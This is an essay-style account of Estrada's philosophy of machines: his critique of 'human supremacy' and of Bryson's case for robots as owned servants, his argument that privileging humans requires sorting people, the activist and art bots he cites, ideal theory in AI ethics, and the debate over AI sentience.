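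Closed paths also occur outside computers. Water follows one when it freezes and thaws back to room temperature, as does an animal when its body returns to equilibrium after a minor disturbance. Estrada argued that these paths are more fundamental than the closure enactivists describe, and that they put computers and organisms "on equal ontological footing". He proposed identifying an organism as the collection of processes and constraints that follows such a path.

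The two-state machine shows how little this requires. It neither makes nor repairs its head or tape, and its two loops are arguably one cycle described in two ways. If freezing water can follow a closed path, following one cannot be enough to make something an organism or an agent. Estrada suggested that the depth of closure might matter less than which states a system's organisation makes available to it. That is more plausible, but he did not say which states a conscious system would need. At most, he showed that being a computer does not by itself rule out being conscious.

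He also applied the idea to a dispute over where consciousness happens. Andy Clark argues that it is probably all in the head, because neurons respond mainly to other neurons and the outside world affects them only through the senses. Many enactivists want the world to be part of experience itself. Estrada accepted Clark's account of the neurons but argued that some of the states they help to maintain involve the world. For example, people balance more easily with their eyes open, because vision and movement support each other, and being balanced is a state of the whole body, not just the brain. But Clark could agree with all of this and still hold that the experience of balancing takes place in the head.

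## Human supremacy, ideal theory and sentience, from 2019

From 2019 Estrada shifted his focus from whether people judge machines fairly to who benefits when people rank humans above machines. In *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020), he credited AI ethics with overcoming its "early awkward obsession with superintelligence scenarios and Turing's test", though he had defended that test two years earlier. He still cited Turing's plea for fair play, but he now relied mainly on critics of racism, colonialism and sexism, above all the political philosopher Charles Mills.

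### What "human supremacy" means

Estrada set out the new approach in "Human supremacy as posthuman risk", which he presented at two conferences in 2019 and published in May 2020. He was responding to a trend of putting "human" or "humanity" in the names of AI policies and institutes, such as France's "AI for Humanity" and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He complained that none of them defined who counts as human. Meanwhile, police forces, armies and lenders were using AI on people society already treated badly.

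Estrada defines human supremacy as the view that public policy should systematically privilege human interests over other interests. He took the term from writers on animal rights and the environment, who use it to attack policies that neglect animals and ecosystems. He wanted it to echo "white supremacy" because "supremacy" refers to institutions and not just to personal prejudice, and a law can favour one group even if no official dislikes the other.

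The echo can also give offence, since racists have long compared the people they oppressed to animals. Estrada took advice from Anthony Nocella, an animal studies scholar who criticised fellow activists for careless comparisons with slavery. Nocella noted that oppressed people organise their own resistance, while animals need humans to campaign for them. Estrada accordingly said that he was comparing a tactic, sorting agents into types and ranking the types, rather than the experiences of robots and oppressed people.

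Animals can suffer, though, and robots apparently cannot. Estrada replied that environmentalists value soil and water, which feel nothing, because ecological communities depend on them. He also cited Kate Darling's observation that US law protects horses but not cows from slaughter for food, although the two animals differ little biologically. His third example was that some traditions, such as Shinto, do not rank humans above everything else. These examples show that people protect things for reasons other than suffering, but they do not show that robots should be protected. Soil matters partly because creatures that can suffer live on it, and the law on horses may be inconsistent.

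### Bryson's case for robots as servants

Estrada's main target was Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics scholar who has advised governments and companies. In 1998 Bryson and Kime responded to predictions that computers would soon take over the world. In the passages Estrada quotes, they traced such fears to "over-identification with machines". They argued that people feel obligations towards those they identify with, starting with themselves and their families. Someone who identifies with a machine may therefore mistake it for a member of society, or spend resources on it that other people need. Bryson and Kime saw the same problem with fine art, since the money that preserves the *Mona Lisa* could go to people in need.

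Bryson turned this into a proposal in "Robots should be slaves" (2010), writing that "robots should be servants you own". She argued that servants are useful, provided nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. Human servants have goals that they deserve to pursue, whereas robots have none for an owner to frustrate unless designers add them. Owners therefore owe a robot only the common decency that applies to any artifact. She also argued that people have limited time and attention for relationships, so attachment to robots leaves less for other relationships.

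In 2015 Bryson apologised for the word, having learned that "you cannot use the term 'slave' without invoking its human history", but she kept the underlying position. She wrote with Diamantis and Grant in 2017 that when equally weighty moral rights of humans and another type of entity conflict, the law should prefer the humans. They described this as a "light thumb on the scale" and accepted the label of speciesism. By then she was also worried that companies would use artificial legal persons to escape tax and liability. In 2018 she argued that it might be wrong to build robots that deserve moral consideration.

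Estrada said he had chosen Bryson because she clearly expressed a view that much of the field shared, not because her work was unusually offensive. She had described domestic service in British villages between 1574 and 1821, when roughly 30% of households employed servants, and called outside help essential where wives and relatives were not available. Estrada asked what the other 70% did. One of his complaints was that Bryson assumed her readers would identify with the masters. This seems fair, and she partly conceded it in her apology.

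He also argued that overestimating what a machine can do does not by itself make it a mistake to identify with it. Sports fans overestimate their teams, and nobody concludes that they should stop supporting them. He added that care for artifacts need not come at the expense of care for people, since public art may well make a society more cohesive. The second argument is stronger than the first, because a fan knows what a team is, but a lonely customer who believes that a companion robot loves him may be paying for something it cannot give.

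Estrada went further and wrote that, for Bryson, the problem with slavery was that people "were enslaving the wrong things". Her remark about servants' goals suggests a better characterisation of her view than his. If slavery is wrong because of what it does to the enslaved, then owning a machine with no goals does not repeat that wrong. He also claimed that Bryson had adapted white supremacist reasoning into a framework for AI policy. But ranking all people above machines is different from ranking some people above others, and Estrada needed an argument that the first leads to the second.

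### Why privileging humans means sorting people

His central argument tries to supply that link. It can be put in four steps:

1. A policy that privileges humans works only if the authorities can tell who is human.
2. They therefore need methods for identifying and classifying humans, if only to avoid mistaking them for robots.
3. The institutions that would use these methods already sort people for surveillance, policing and exclusion.
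4. The policy therefore exposes people to the same sorting that it was meant to keep for machines.

Estrada added that a policy of this kind leaves the system of abuse in place and merely declares humans exempt from it. The exemption protects people only as far as the authorities are willing to recognise them as human. He quoted Mills's observation that, through most of history, most humans have not been socially recognised as persons.

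Suppose a social network bans automated accounts. It cannot see who is typing, so it asks the owners of suspicious accounts for identity documents. A spammer can buy a forged document, but a dissident who writes under a false name has to choose between being exposed and staying silent. Estrada had some real evidence of similar problems. People on social media were already calling others bots to discredit them. In 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had also opposed a Californian bill on bot disclosure because a general labelling rule would apply to bots that people use for protected speech.

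Bryson might answer that her preference for humans is only a tie-breaker, which is much weaker than supremacy. That would not answer the sorting argument, because a court must know which party is human to apply even a tie-breaker.

The argument has less force offline, where nobody needs an identity check to tell a delivery robot from a pedestrian. Online, a law could also presume that every account belongs to a human until someone shows otherwise, which would put the burden of proof on the authorities. Other policies involve sorting too, including Estrada's own social-role defence, which requires someone to decide which machines need protection. Officials can also abuse classifications by role, for example by tying a migrant's right to stay to a particular job. Estrada wrote that human supremacists will "inevitably" end up fitting people into systems of abuse. He showed only that this is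 a risk, which is all his title claims.

### The #Tanhuato and #botALLY bots

Estrada ended the paper with two groups who used bots for good purposes. The first were human rights activists in Mexico, who used Twitter bots around the hashtag #Tanhuato to get past state censorship. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues, who studied the case, wrote that whether the bots were benevolent depended on perspective. The armed forces saw them as an attack on military honour, while Mexico's human rights commission saw them as helping people find a report on abuses. Estrada concluded that in such conditions "silencing bots is silencing people".

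This supports the sorting argument, because a rule that allows good bots and bans bad ones gives a lot of power to whoever decides which are which. It supports robot rights much less. The #Tanhuato bots deserve protection because activists were speaking through them. Similarly, a government that smashes a printing press wrongs its owner and her readers, whether or not it also wrongs the press, and Bryson could agree with all of this.

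The second group were bot developers who organised under #botALLY, a hashtag that also appears in Estrada's online profile. When Twitter changed its automation policy in a way that threatened many harmless bots, the developers persuaded the company to let some continue. One organiser, Darius Kazemi, ran a bot that swapped the subjects of two news headlines. When the subjects were of different genders, the result sometimes looked like a transphobic joke. After complaints, Kazemi wrote a filter to catch such headlines, explaining that he did not want his bots to do anything he would not do himself.

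Estrada took this as evidence against Bryson's fear that attachment to machines weakens concern for people. Kazemi identified closely with his bots, so he took more care over how they affected other people. This is one developer's example, but it shows that attachment to machines and concern for people can go together.

In another respect, #botALLY is closer to Bryson than to Estrada. One of the community's guidelines was "A bot is an extension of its creator's will", which is close to the idea that Estrada's dissertation tried to refute. Like Bryson, who wants humans to be responsible for what robots do, Kazemi accepted responsibility because he regarded the bot's behaviour as his own. He told Estrada that the name had always been "a bit tongue in cheek", more a banner for people who made art bots than a declaration of friendship with robots.

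### Human rights without an ideal human

AI ethicists who reject human supremacy may seem to lose their best grounds for protecting people. Estrada found a solution to this problem in the work of the feminist philosopher Serene Khader. Some feminists have treated Western liberal values as the goal for every society, which their critics call imperialism. But rejecting all universal values seems to leave feminists unable to criticise anyone. Khader defines feminism as opposition to sexist oppression. She argues that people can oppose this oppression wherever they find it, in ways that suit local conditions and moral language, without first agreeing on what a good society looks like.

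Estrada likewise wanted AI ethicists to begin with existing oppression and try to reduce it. They could keep using human rights law, because it brings money and international cooperation to people who need them. But they should not treat the human being as the model that anything else must match to matter.

This makes his position more moderate than the phrase "human supremacy" suggests. It also complicates the sorting argument, since human rights law classifies agents by type and protects only one type. If Estrada can accept that because it helps people, he must object only to classification used to justify mistreating whatever falls outside the favoured category. Bryson would presumably reply that a robot, like a toaster, can't be mistreated, so the dispute would again be about what robots are.

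### Does the debate distract from human welfare?

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk made the opposing case in "Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" (2020). They argued that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights, and that debating robot rights draws attention away from people whom AI systems harm, for example through biased decisions or exploitative work. According to Estrada, they declared their "full agreement" with Bryson's focus on human well-being and disagreed with her only because they thought nobody could dehumanise something that was never human. Estrada cited this as a sign that human supremacist thinking was still finding support. In 2024 Birhane, van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale published a longer attack, *Debunking Robot Rights*. It is unclear whether Bryson or any of these three has replied to Estrada.

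Estrada and Birhane also have common ground. His workshop paper cited Birhane's work on oppression in support of his own account of AI ethics, and in 2023 he listed two more of Birhane's papers among his sources. Their disagreement is about whether concern for the standing of robots competes with concern for people.

Estrada used the example of Kiwibots, which delivered food in the San Francisco Bay Area while people in Colombia steered them for less than $2 an hour, to show that a neat division between humans and robots misdescribes the real arrangement. That seems right, because looking only at the machine leaves out the worker. But a right for the robot to use the pavement would mainly help the company, while a minimum wage would help the operator. If ethics should start with actual injustice, as Estrada says, Birhane and van Dijk seem to have the better priorities here.

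### "Ideal theory in AI ethics"

The 2020 paper on human supremacy includes Mills's critique of ideal theory, but that November Estrada applied the critique to his whole field in a short paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Mills accepted that everyone has to simplify, but argued that ideal theorists rely so heavily on idealised models of people and institutions that they neglect actual injustice. Such theories, he thought, appeal most to privileged people because their lives come closest to the ideal.

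Estrada wanted to explain why AI ethics was flourishing as an academic subject while the industry it studied kept behaving badly. He admitted that the evidence favoured the cynical explanation, that companies fund ethics research to look respectable, but he looked for one that assumed good faith. He proposed that researchers sincerely care about justice but spend their effort on abstractions. He was following a 2020 paper in which Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton made this criticism of research on algorithmic fairness. They had not asked why researchers found ideals attractive, and Estrada offered three explanations.

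The first is that the discourse is unstable. AI ethics brings together people from many disciplines, so even senior scholars are beginners in some part of any discussion. A philosopher and a programmer can easily agree that fairness is good and build something together on that basis, but they will find it much harder to agree on what fairness requires in a particular case. Estrada thought a focus on how AI harms people could unify the field, as it does in books by Ruha Benjamin, Virginia Eubanks and Safiya Noble. He did not want to solve the problem by keeping outsiders away.

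The second explanation is systemic oppression. AI ethicists benefit from the unjust conditions they work in, and abstraction lets them avoid saying so. They criticise particular algorithms but seldom argue for banning a technology. Estrada complained that the field had produced "a thousand models of fairness" but no consensus on contact-tracing apps or police contracts.

Capital is the third. Researchers had paid far less attention to working conditions in the technology industry than to police surveillance, even though tech workers were organising some of the strongest resistance. Estrada also cited Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared technology companies' funding of ethics research with the tobacco industry's influence on research into smoking.

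The last two explanations are hard to tell apart from the cynical one. If researchers avoid certain subjects because companies pay for their conferences, the companies are getting what the cynic says they paid for, whatever the researchers intend. Estrada gave no figures for how much of the literature is ideal theory, so the paper is best read as an insider's diagnosis, and he included himself among those who benefit. He may also have been too hard on models of fairness. An auditor who finds that a face recognition system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women still needs some standard of fairness to say what is wrong.

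### "AIdeal" and the question of sentience

In "AIdeal: Sentience and Ideology" (2023), a 51-page article in the *Journal of Social Computing*, Estrada applied the same critique to the debate over whether AI could be sentient. He argued that the debate is fundamentally about how to classify agents, and that people bring to it ideals about agency, identity, value and what separates living things from artifacts. He called these background ideals the AIdeal, and traced them through ancient, early modern and twentieth-century philosophy. His sources range from Aristotle's *De Anima* to Searle, and include Londa Schiebinger's study of the gender politics behind the word "mammal".

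Estrada claimed that tensions among these ideals make artificial sentience "both necessary and impossible". A possible example is a chatbot that holds a conversation, remembers its user and makes plans. Many people think that only something with an inner life can really be an agent, or matter for its own sake. If they regard the chatbot as an agent, it seems they must also regard it as sentient. But many also think that an artifact exists for its makers' purposes, unlike a living creature, which has a good of its own. On that view, the chatbot cannot be sentient, however well it talks. Someone who holds both ideals will feel pulled in both directions, and more strongly as the chatbot improves.

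Estrada did not think anyone had to reconcile the ideals. He proposed to "deflate" the question of sentience by turning to participation, an idea he had used since his dissertation, and to the material conditions in which people and machines work together. In the chatbot's case, that would mean asking who runs it, who depends on it, whose labour went into it and what would happen to its users if the company shut it down. People can investigate these questions without knowing whether the chatbot feels anything, and the answers would settle many practical disputes.

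They would not settle every one. A conflict between two ideals may only show that one of them is false. Perhaps some artifacts can have a good of their own, or a thing can be an agent without feeling anything. Evidence might also help. Estrada cited a review of neural and behavioural evidence on whether insects feel pain, a question that once looked just as hopeless.

Participation is also the wrong question when the possible victim is the machine itself. An animal alone in a laboratory cage has almost no part in social life, but it can still suffer. If a machine could suffer, so could a copy of it that ran on a private server and never spoke to anyone. People could learn a great deal from Estrada's approach about the chatbot that millions use, but almost nothing about that copy. Estrada continued his work on machine minds with *Can a robot hand grasp?* in 2024.
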